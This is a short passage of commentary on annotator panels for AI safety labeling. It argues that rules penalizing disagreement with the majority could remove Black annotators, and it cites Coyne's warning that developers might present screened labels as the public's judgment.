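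If annotators had authority, a representative panel would vote and the developer would accept the result. The rules for joining and leaving the panel would then matter as much as the vote. If most of the panel called this reply safe, a rule that penalized disagreeing with the majority would count against 70% of the Black members but only 36% of the White members. After enough similar items, the rule would remove many of the people most likely to notice this kind of harm.

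A developer may be tempted to claim the benefits of several roles at once. Coyne warns that a developer could present its labels as the public's judgment while screening annotators for agreement with its own staff. If the model later caused harm, the public would seem to share responsibility for decisions the developer had made itself.
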